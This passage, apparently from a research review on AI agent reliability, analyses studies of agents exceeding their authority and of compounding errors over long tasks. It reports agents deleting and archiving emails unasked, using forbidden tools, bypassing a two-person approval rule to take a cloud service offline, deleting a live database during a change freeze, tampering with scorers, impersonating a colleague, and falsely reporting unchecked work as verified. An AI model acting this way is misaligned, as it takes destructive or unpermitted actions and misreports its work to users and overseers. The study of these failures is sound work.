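Different kinds of overreach tend to occur at different points in a run. Agents usually collect excess data between about 20% and 50% of the way through. They mostly expand the task or keep working too long between 60% and 80%, and mostly use forbidden tools after 70%. In the email example, an agent might search the manager's mailbox before writing the draft, then schedule a meeting nobody asked for after finishing it. The researchers suggest limiting how much an agent can look up early on, and later checking whether it has already done what the user wanted. The pattern may partly reflect where the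 researchers placed the temptations.

In these tasks, the result of a permitted action tempts the agent to overstep. For instance, the contact record might mention a recent complaint, which makes the customer's private history look worth reading. An isolated-prompt test that scored only the agent's response to the original request would end before the agent saw that result.

Overreach was also consistent across repeated attempts. Three models overstepped in more than half of their runs. On tasks where they overstepped at least once, each did so in 83% to 86% of its attempts on average. A tester who can build the right situation may therefore need only a few attempts to find the overreach.

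Many unauthorised actions do no obvious damage. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails could be archived or deleted. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several conversations and deleted a few messages. They turn out to be promotions, so the user loses nothing important. A test that checks only for harm would pass this run, even though the user asked only for advice.

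In matched tasks, agents exceeded their authority only slightly less often when the unauthorised action would directly cause harm (17.9% of runs) than when it would not (20.8%). This suggests that λ, the agent's concern for side effects in the earlier arithmetic, is low, although some agents may not have recognised the harm.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Asking may not have caused the difference, because a more cautious agent may both ask more often and overstep less. The user in these tests was also a simulation that replied only when the agent contacted it and refused any unauthorised action the agent proposed. A hurried person might approve such a proposal without reading it closely. Each question also takes some of the time that the user hoped to save.

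### Frequency in daily use

Measuring how often agents overstep in daily use would require a random sample of real runs and a way to check each one against what the user had authorised. The public evidence consists of complaints and news reports, which show what goes wrong but leave out the runs that went well.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect, such as exceeding the request or falsely reporting that it had finished, and excluded complaints that an agent was not capable enough. A language model found such failures in 4,367 posts, or 2.7%.

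That percentage is a share of Reddit posts, not the rate at which agents fail. A post may describe months of successful use or only ask about prices. People are also more likely to write about unusual or costly failures than minor ones. The researchers set their classifier to avoid false alarms, and in a validation sample it missed about a third of the failures that human readers found. They used Reddit to learn what kinds of failure exist, and warn that it can't reliably show how common they are.

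They also presented failure scenarios to 73 experienced agent users. The failures these users considered most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. If the users are right, complaints will underrepresent the most serious overreach. For example, a user will probably notice when an agent runs for an hour without progress, but may never learn that an agent read a confidential file.

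Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* is another collection of complaints, with 3,607 reports from places such as the code-sharing site GitHub and the discussion forum Hacker News. Nobody has verified the reports. A language model labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and 6.6% as unauthorised access, and one report can have several labels. Of all the reports, 40.7% described no real damage and 3.4% described irreversible or critical harm.

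Collections of news reports contain more serious cases. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 695 incidents from two public databases, using a broad definition of an agent that includes some chatbots. In one incident, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's high-level access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In another, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database during a ban on changes.

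Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, one of which is acting beyond what users understood they had delegated. All 12 occurred both when a person took part in each step and when the agent worked largely on its own. Closer supervision therefore doesn't rule out any of them, though it may make them rarer or easier to stop. The databases don't show whether it does, because they rarely record how many approvals an agent needed or how broad its permissions were. They also omit harmless overreach like the deleted promotions, since the researchers included only incidents that had caused a failure or harm.

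### Do more capable agents overstep less?

The results from Cao and colleagues suggest that overreach does not disappear as models improve, even though a better model should understand more of what its user leaves unsaid. The table shows seven of their 13 models.

| Model | Completed the task | Overstepped | Completed it without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
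| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Models that completed more tasks also tended to overstep more, with a correlation of about 0.86 across all 13 models, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Ministral-3-14B completed the most tasks within the user's limits, but seven models completed more when Cao and colleagues also counted tasks in which the model overstepped.

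Part of the explanation may be that an agent can take a shortcut only if it gets far enough to find one. If *r* is the chance that it reaches the shortcut and *t* is the chance that it then takes it, the overreach rate is *r* × *t*. A weak agent with *r* = 0.3 and *t* = 0.5 oversteps in 15% of runs. A stronger agent with *r* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.3 oversteps in about 29%, even though it is less likely to take a shortcut it reaches. Llama-4-Maverick failed at nearly three-quarters of the tasks, so its low overreach rate is little evidence of restraint.

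An experiment with different harnesses supports this explanation. Cao and colleagues ran four of the models in a harness that separates planning from execution. The share of runs in which Qwen3.6-35B-A3B overstepped fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task also fell, from 94% to 23%. Two other models showed the same pattern less sharply or from a lower starting point. The fourth, a small Llama model, became less competent and more likely to overstep, so opportunity can't explain all of the overstepping.

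Overreach doesn't rise steadily with a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it). Among the Qwen models, the overreach rate climbs from 45% at 4 billion parameters to 61% at 35 billion, then drops to 43% at 397 billion. All of them complete more than 90% of the tasks, so differences in competence can't explain much of this variation. The models also differ in design and training, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

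Giving a model more time to think does not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues found unauthorised actions in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. The effect varied between models, so some may have improved with more effort while others got worse.

Newer models can combine high capability with a low rate of overreach. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. This overlaps with overreach but isn't identical to it. In one scenario, an agent has to free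 up space in storage that several teams share, and it deletes a large file that another team is still using.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models Gray Swan tested. Faisal reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are imprecise (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), so the exact order of the best models is uncertain, but the imprecision is far too small to explain the gap between the best models and the worst. Gray Swan sells private tests to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

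The rates also differ between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Developers' training choices, and not only general gains in ability, probably account for much of the difference. A stronger model therefore won't necessarily follow the pattern that Cao and colleagues found across their 13 models.

A model with a low rate on one set of scenarios may have a higher rate on another. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version of the model that came first in Gray Swan's test. It used the chess program in every game under Hoang's original prompt and tried to attack an outsider in 32% of AISI's simulated exercises. OpenAI may have corrected the problem between the two versions, or Gray Swan's scenarios may not include the situations that trigger it. Finding out would require running both versions on the same tests.

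## How does a small error rate per step add up over a long task?

A low failure rate can still matter to someone who uses an agent often. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. If every run carried that risk independently, a user who delegated 100 such tasks would have a 55% chance of the agent cheating at least once. The risk compounds in the same way within a run, where an agent may take hundreds of steps and one bad step can spoil the result.

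### The arithmetic of many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and can't repair a mistake, it completes a task of *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. To find the longest task that the agent completes at a success rate *s*, set *pⁿ* = *s* and take logarithms:

n = ln s / ln p

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 69-step task about half the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time.

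| Correct per step | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 61% | 45 steps | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 2,231 steps | 6,931 steps |

A small gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a score on isolated prompts, but it makes the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time about ten times longer. When errors are rare, that length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Models that all score above 99% on a test suite can therefore differ greatly in what they can do as agents.

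This is the mild grade of nonlinearity, so isolated prompts are enough to predict all of it, but in practice it is hard to measure *p* precisely enough. Even a perfect score on a large suite does not rule out frequent failures in long runs. An agent with *p* = 99.7% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 prompts, yet it would fail 26% of 100-step tasks.

Success often falls roughly as *pⁿ*. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared three shapes of decline using 10,664 trajectories of varying length, and *pⁿ* fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at a threshold, which a fixed *p* cannot produce, and strong models stayed near perfect until they reached a critical length. Even in the 28 combinations where *pⁿ* fitted best, fitting better than two other shapes is weak evidence that *p* stayed constant.

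### Measuring length in human time

Most real tasks don't divide into equal, countable steps. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, measured this way, at which it succeeds in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity complete most of the tasks against the clock, and METR averages their successful times. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results:

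S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *S(t)* is the success rate on tasks that take a human time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long it can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as one 1,000-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. A failure on these tasks usually means only that the agent didn't complete the task, not that it did harm.

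In March 2025 the best agent had a horizon of 59 minutes. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

### A constant chance of failure

Few people would delegate three days of work to an agent with a 50% chance of failing, so the length of task an agent can complete at higher success rates matters more to users. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate that length.

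The *hazard* is the chance that a run fails at a given point, provided it has not failed before. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent's hazard is the same in every minute of human work. This is the *pⁿ* formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with every additional *h* of task length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

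S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord drew such curves over METR's published results for six agents. The curves fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the model is right, long tasks probably consist of many subtasks in sequence, failing any one of them fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. But Ord made no formal statistical comparison and called the results only suggestive.

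If the hazard rate is constant, an agent's horizon at success rate *s* is ln *s* / ln 0.5 times its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

Under this model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 8.7 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks that take 23 minutes. Each additional nine of reliability divides the task length by about ten, so at 99.9% the agent could be trusted only with tasks that take a human little more than two minutes.

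Under the same model, if the hazard keeps halving every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon will reach 27 hours about six months after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon will do so about 22 months after. These figures are extrapolated from the 50% horizon, and METR has not measured them.

### How firm are the horizons?

Some measured 80% horizons are much shorter than a constant hazard predicts, which is about a third of the 50% horizon. A research note by METR (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour. A constant hazard would give an 80% horizon of nearly four hours.

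Part of the gap comes from the curve, which assumes almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the whole fit. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

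The choice of tasks matters even more. The suite that METR analysed has only about 230 tasks, so the confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about 7. The human times are uncertain too, because METR averages only successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than the length of task an agent can handle today.

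### Falling and rising hazards

A hazard can change during a task. It might fall if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start, because an agent that gets past the first steps has probably understood it correctly. It might rise if the agent loses track of a growing history, or if its earlier errors make new ones more likely.

A curve called the Weibull distribution covers all three cases with one extra number, *k*:

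S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant if *k* = 1, falls during the task if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. When another researcher reanalyzed METR's data with this curve, the fitted *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The reanalysis changed Ord's mind in February 2026, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

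The value of *k* greatly changes the predictions, even when the 50% horizon is fixed. The table shows how long a task an agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete at other success rates. The value 0.6 comes from older models, and 1.5 only illustrates a rising hazard.

| Success rate | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Rising hazard (*k* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86 hours | 54 hours | 43 hours |
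| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 4.1 hours | 8.7 hours | 12.7 hours |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes | 23 minutes | 96 minutes |

If an agent's chance of failing at each step falls as a task goes on, it will succeed more often on tasks longer than its horizon, and less often on shorter ones, than an agent with the same horizon and a constant chance of failure. This is because more of its failures happen early, where they affect short tasks too.

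Existing data can't determine the values in the 99% row. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### The same curve from different causes

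The fitted *k* describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. METR's data do not directly show what happens during a run, because the one-hour and ten-hour results come from different tasks, and the data record whether each run succeeded but not when it went wrong.

When tasks vary in difficulty, the average hazard can fall over time even if the hazard of each run stays constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard during each task. At the start, the average hazard is 0.38 per hour. After five hours, only 3% of the runs on the harder tasks have survived, compared with 71% on the easier ones, and the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.10 per hour. It has fallen by three-quarters only because most runs on the harder tasks have failed.

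Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) models it in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In Zhao's model, each task has its own difficulty, which multiplies the hazard throughout the task, and the mix of difficulties is the same at every task length. A horizon curve with slope *β* could then come from any within-task *k* equal to *β* or higher, so even a perfectly measured METR-style or Weibull curve cannot rule out a rising hazard.

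If the 80% horizon on METR's curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, then *β* is below 1, and the hazard could be falling, constant or rising. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, so the pattern that looked like evidence for a falling hazard is also consistent with a constant or rising one.

Human minutes may also measure difficulty unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A hazard per human minute could appear to fall between 2 and 30 minutes simply because the extra minutes add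 little difficulty.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once helps to separate these explanations. For example, an agent might succeed half the time on each of two test suites. In the first, it has an independent 50% chance of success on each run of every task, so two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. In the second, it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest, so two runs both succeed 50% of the time. Because the average scores are the same, repeated runs are needed to tell the two cases apart.

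Real agents fall between these extremes. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the figure would be about 60%.

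The earlier figure of 42% for three successes in a row is correct for a single task with a 75% success rate. If 75% is the average over a suite, the average chance of three successes on a task can be anything from 42% to 75%. The agreement between runs of the same task also means that retrying a failed task will help less often than the average suggests.

Zhao uses repeated runs to estimate *k* within tasks. Suppose a task of length *t* and difficulty *Z* succeeds with probability e^(−Z(t/c)^k), where *c* is a fixed unit of time. Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2Z(t/c)^k), which is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This equality holds at every difficulty, so it also holds for the average over all tasks.

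A tester can therefore compare an agent's ordinary 50% horizon with the task length at which two runs have a 50% chance of both succeeding. If the ordinary horizon is four hours, the second length would be two hours under a constant hazard, about 1 hour 16 minutes if *k* were 0.6, and about 2 hours 50 minutes if *k* were 2.

Using this method, Zhao found no sign of a falling hazard in METR's public data. Zhao tried many variations of the analysis, and in those treated as formal evidence, no model's uncertainty range lay entirely on the falling side. For the strongest models, most ranges lay on the rising side, including nine out of ten in the newer data release. But that finding is fragile. It disappeared for all ten models when Zhao excluded tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. Runs launched together may also share a fault, such as a broken server, which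 would make the hazard look more like a rising one.

### The remaining assumption

Repeated runs show what happens within a task only if the beginning of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao calls this the *prefix assumption*. It requires the first hour of a ten-hour task to be no harder, on the whole, than a one-hour task. The assumption could easily be false, since a longer task may come with more files to read and more instructions to remember from the start.

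Final results alone usually can't expose the problem. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. As long as success falls with task length, one can draw a single declining curve through the results, as if every short task were the beginning of a longer one. Zhao proves that when the final results are compatible with this assumption, no statistical method that uses only those results can tell whether it is true. Testers need to check runs partway through, at a point fixed in advance, and preferably give the agent short and long versions of the same task.

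Zhao did this with chains of simple arithmetic. The prompt gives a starting number and two lists. At each step the model multiplies its latest result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A program can check every step. Each chain has a short version of 24 steps and a long version of 48 steps that begins with the same 24. Each experiment used 100 new chains, and the model attempted each one eight times at each length.

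Zhao wrote down the plans for all four experiments in advance. The table shows how much less often the model got the shared first steps right when they were part of the longer task. One experiment appears twice because Zhao ran it with two settings for the randomness of the model's output.

| Experiment | Model | Task lengths | Loss on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 15.5 points |
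| Replication, more random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 14.0 points |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 steps | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 steps | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) and 573 of 800 long ones (72%), so a test on the short version would have overestimated accuracy on the same steps of the long version. In the replication with recommended settings, the loss was concentrated near the end of those 24 steps. The model failed at steps 19 to 24 in 1.8% of the runs that reached them when the task ended at step 24, and in 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

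The experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail badly even when the shared steps are identical. They used small open models doing arithmetic without tools, so they don't measure how large the effect is in agents.

### Why the same steps became harder

To find the cause, Zhao gave models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 percentage points, and asking for more results had little or no further effect. The longer lists added only 144 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), far fewer than researchers usually use to study such losses. They also led the model to write about 40% more, so it may struggle to find the right entry or to keep track of a longer chain of reasoning.

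Longer lists lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 16.9 points, and asking for more results lowered it by another 11.4. Part of the second drop may come from runs in which the model gave no usable answer, which were more common on the longest tasks.

The same experiments give more direct evidence of a rising hazard. If the average hazard stays level or falls, the success rate over a whole chain should be at least the square of the success rate over its first half. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points below that square, averaged over the chains, and for gpt-oss-20b it was 13 points below. So for at least some chains, the risk built up faster in the second half than in the first. This comparison uses the halfway point and the end of the same runs, so it doesn't depend on the prefix assumption.

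When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, the error rate fell back to about the level of a short task. The shorter lists or the absence of the model's earlier reasoning may explain this. A user could divide an agent's long job in the same way, but would have to check the intermediate result before starting each new part.

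## Why do early errors persist instead of being corrected?

An agent at work rarely gets the fresh start that Zhao gave the model halfway through its arithmetic. It continues from its own earlier steps, including its mistakes, and one mistake can make the next more likely, so its errors are not independent.

### How one mistake can lead to many

Researchers studied this problem in game-playing programs long before language models could use tools. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions. If the expert is a good driver, the recordings come mostly from the middle of the road. A program that drifts to the edge has few examples of how to steer there, so it is likely to steer badly again.

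Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how far such errors can multiply. Take a task of *T* steps and a program that errs with probability *ε* at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have met. In the worst case, it errs at every step after its first mistake. A simplified version of the argument has three steps:

1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most *ε*.
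2. A first mistake at step *t* leads to at most *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes, including itself.
3. Multiplying these and adding up over all the steps gives a limit on the expected number of mistakes:

ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

With *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is about 50 mistakes. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be *εT*, or 1. The limit is somewhat loose because a first mistake at step 80, for example, requires 79 correct steps before it, so its probability is less than half of *ε*. An exact calculation for the same worst case gives about 37 mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's limit is *εT*², about twice as large as the simplified one, because it also covers programs whose mistakes cluster at the start.

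The extra growth disappears if mistakes are easy to recover from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines *u* as the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The expected extra cost is at most *uεT*. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the task. With *u* = 3, the limit in the example falls from 50 to 3.

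This result holds only if *ε* is the error rate in the situations the program itself creates. The training method DAgger therefore lets the program act, collects the expert's choice for each situation the program reaches, and adds those choices to the training data.

A suite of isolated prompts usually measures *ε* in situations testers have prepared. Over 100 steps, an agent that errs on 1% of those prompts might make one mistake or 37, depending on what it does after the first. The formulas describe a worst case, but language models may do much better because developers train them partly by rewarding success on whole tasks, during which the models encounter their own mistakes.

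### Planting errors in a model's history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's past errors make new ones more likely. The task needs no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

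Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline came from new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, which is an effect of length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of planted errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. They suggest it happens because language models learn to produce text that fits what came before, and another wrong total fits a history full of wrong totals.

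Larger models overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. DeepSeek-V3 and other models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as more errors were planted. Qwen3 models that reason before answering stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training with rewards may have made these models less likely to continue a pattern. The prompt also left out their reasoning from earlier turns, so they may have worked out each turn independently.

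Telling a model to check its previous total before continuing did not reliably help, and some models made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this only suits tasks where older turns no longer matter.

### Do agents behave the same way?

The models in that experiment are now old, and adding numbers is unlike most of an agent's work. An agent usually receives an error message when its action fails, which might help it recover.

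Wang, An and colleagues (*The Cost of Failure*, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. They stopped runs partway through and added failed actions, with their error messages, to the history. The agent then continued in the same household with the same number of actions left. For comparison, they added neutral text of equal length to other copies of the run. The table shows how much each addition changed the success rate, in percentage points. Each range covers additions made a quarter of the way and halfway through the run.

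| Added to the history | One turn | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions | −4.3 to −4.7 | −5.7 to −6.0 | −8.2 to −8.8 |
| Neutral text | −0.9 to −2.3 | −3.0 to −3.8 | −5.6 to −5.9 |

Past failures lowered success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral text did. Without this comparison, their effect would look much larger. In ordinary ALFWorld runs, Qwen3-8B succeeded 40.1% of the time when it had no failed actions, and 6.7% of the time when failed actions made up at least 40% of its history. Hard tasks probably explain much of that gap, because they cause both failed actions and failed runs.

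Other experiments from 2026 suggest that the effect depends on the task and on whose errors the history contains. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents based on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Rewriting the error message made almost no difference, while a second copy of the failed call strengthened the tendency. But *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) reports that a model was less likely to repeat its own preferred move after it failed if the failure stayed in its history than if the researchers deleted it. Experiments with planted errors may therefore exaggerate the harm, since they often use mistakes the model would not have made itself. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports the opposite of Sinha and colleagues' result for models keeping a simple count, though it covers only one family of models, without reasoning.

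Reasoning only partly protects agents from persistent errors. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as other models on some tasks, but less often than them on a test of logic. In Anthropic's security incident, Mythos 5 reasoned before it acted, but its history still biased its judgement. An agent's history can mislead it even without obvious error messages.

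### When the error is also in the world

Deleting mistakes from an agent's history does not undo their effects on files, databases or calendars. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 unfinished tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. They let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point and measured how many of the next two or three entries needing work ended up correct.

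A truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised the score to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history to show that the agent had saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The score fell to 44%, from 50% with the original history. The correct value was visible in both edited versions, so seeing it was not enough to raise the score. The false history may have made the faulty entry look finished.

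A similar mismatch can arise without anyone editing the history. Of the 1,074 original runs that agents declared finished, 393 (37%) had a plan containing a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as saved. The tool had saved the value as asked, but the agent could easily take the confirmation as a sign that the value was right.

### Where errors enter longer runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent used the administration page of the company's chat program to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

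The researchers also analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of which were attempts to answer research questions. They traced each failure to the earliest mistake that led to it. In the 88 runs where they could measure its position, that mistake typically came 18% of the way through.

The agents often had the information they needed to notice the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on this evidence in only seven. Sometimes an agent mentioned the evidence and carried on. One agent, whose job was to check a list of gyms, noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

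An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response fully removed the original error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief that had led to the previous one, so they soon got stuck again. Returning the agents to an earlier state would have been enough to correct the error in only 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, which the restored agents would have followed again.

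The researchers found no complete repairs partly because of how they chose their cases. They studied only failed runs and looked for errors that contributed to the failure, which excluded any error that was fully repaired. The agents did repair some other mistakes.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) gives a better idea of how much recovering from errors helps, because it includes successful runs. Among its 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of those in which they recovered from every error, 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none, and 18.0% of those in which they recovered from only some. Partial recovery was no better than none, perhaps because one remaining error can still block the task. But a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so those tasks may also have been harder.

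### How reliable are the labels?

Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude label the 95 runs and did not measure how well humans agreed with its labels, but for 88 runs they could compare its choice of the decisive mistake with an existing human label. The two were within one step of each other in 52 of these (59%). Claude chose an earlier step in 37, partly because it was labeling the origin of the error, whereas the human annotators had labeled the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

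In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), human experts examined 220 other failed runs to find the first step at which failure became inevitable. These steps were mostly early in Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, which have a fixed design, but were spread throughout the run in Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task. The experts' agreement on the exact step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

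Automated methods did much worse. The best one identified the same step as the experts in a third of runs, even though it had the correct final answer and could rerun parts of the task. Early mistakes can be especially hard to find because their effects appear much later. In Magentic-One, one method found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third.

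Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested AI-made labels by restarting agents from different points in failed programming runs and estimating the chance of success from each point. If a label identifies the step that ruined the run, the chance of success should drop at that step. It did not drop for 66% of the labels from four leading AI models, and only seven of 188 answers named the decisive step. The 18% figure is therefore a rough guide to where errors first appear, and weaker evidence of when a run became hard to save.

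### How an agent can lose an instruction

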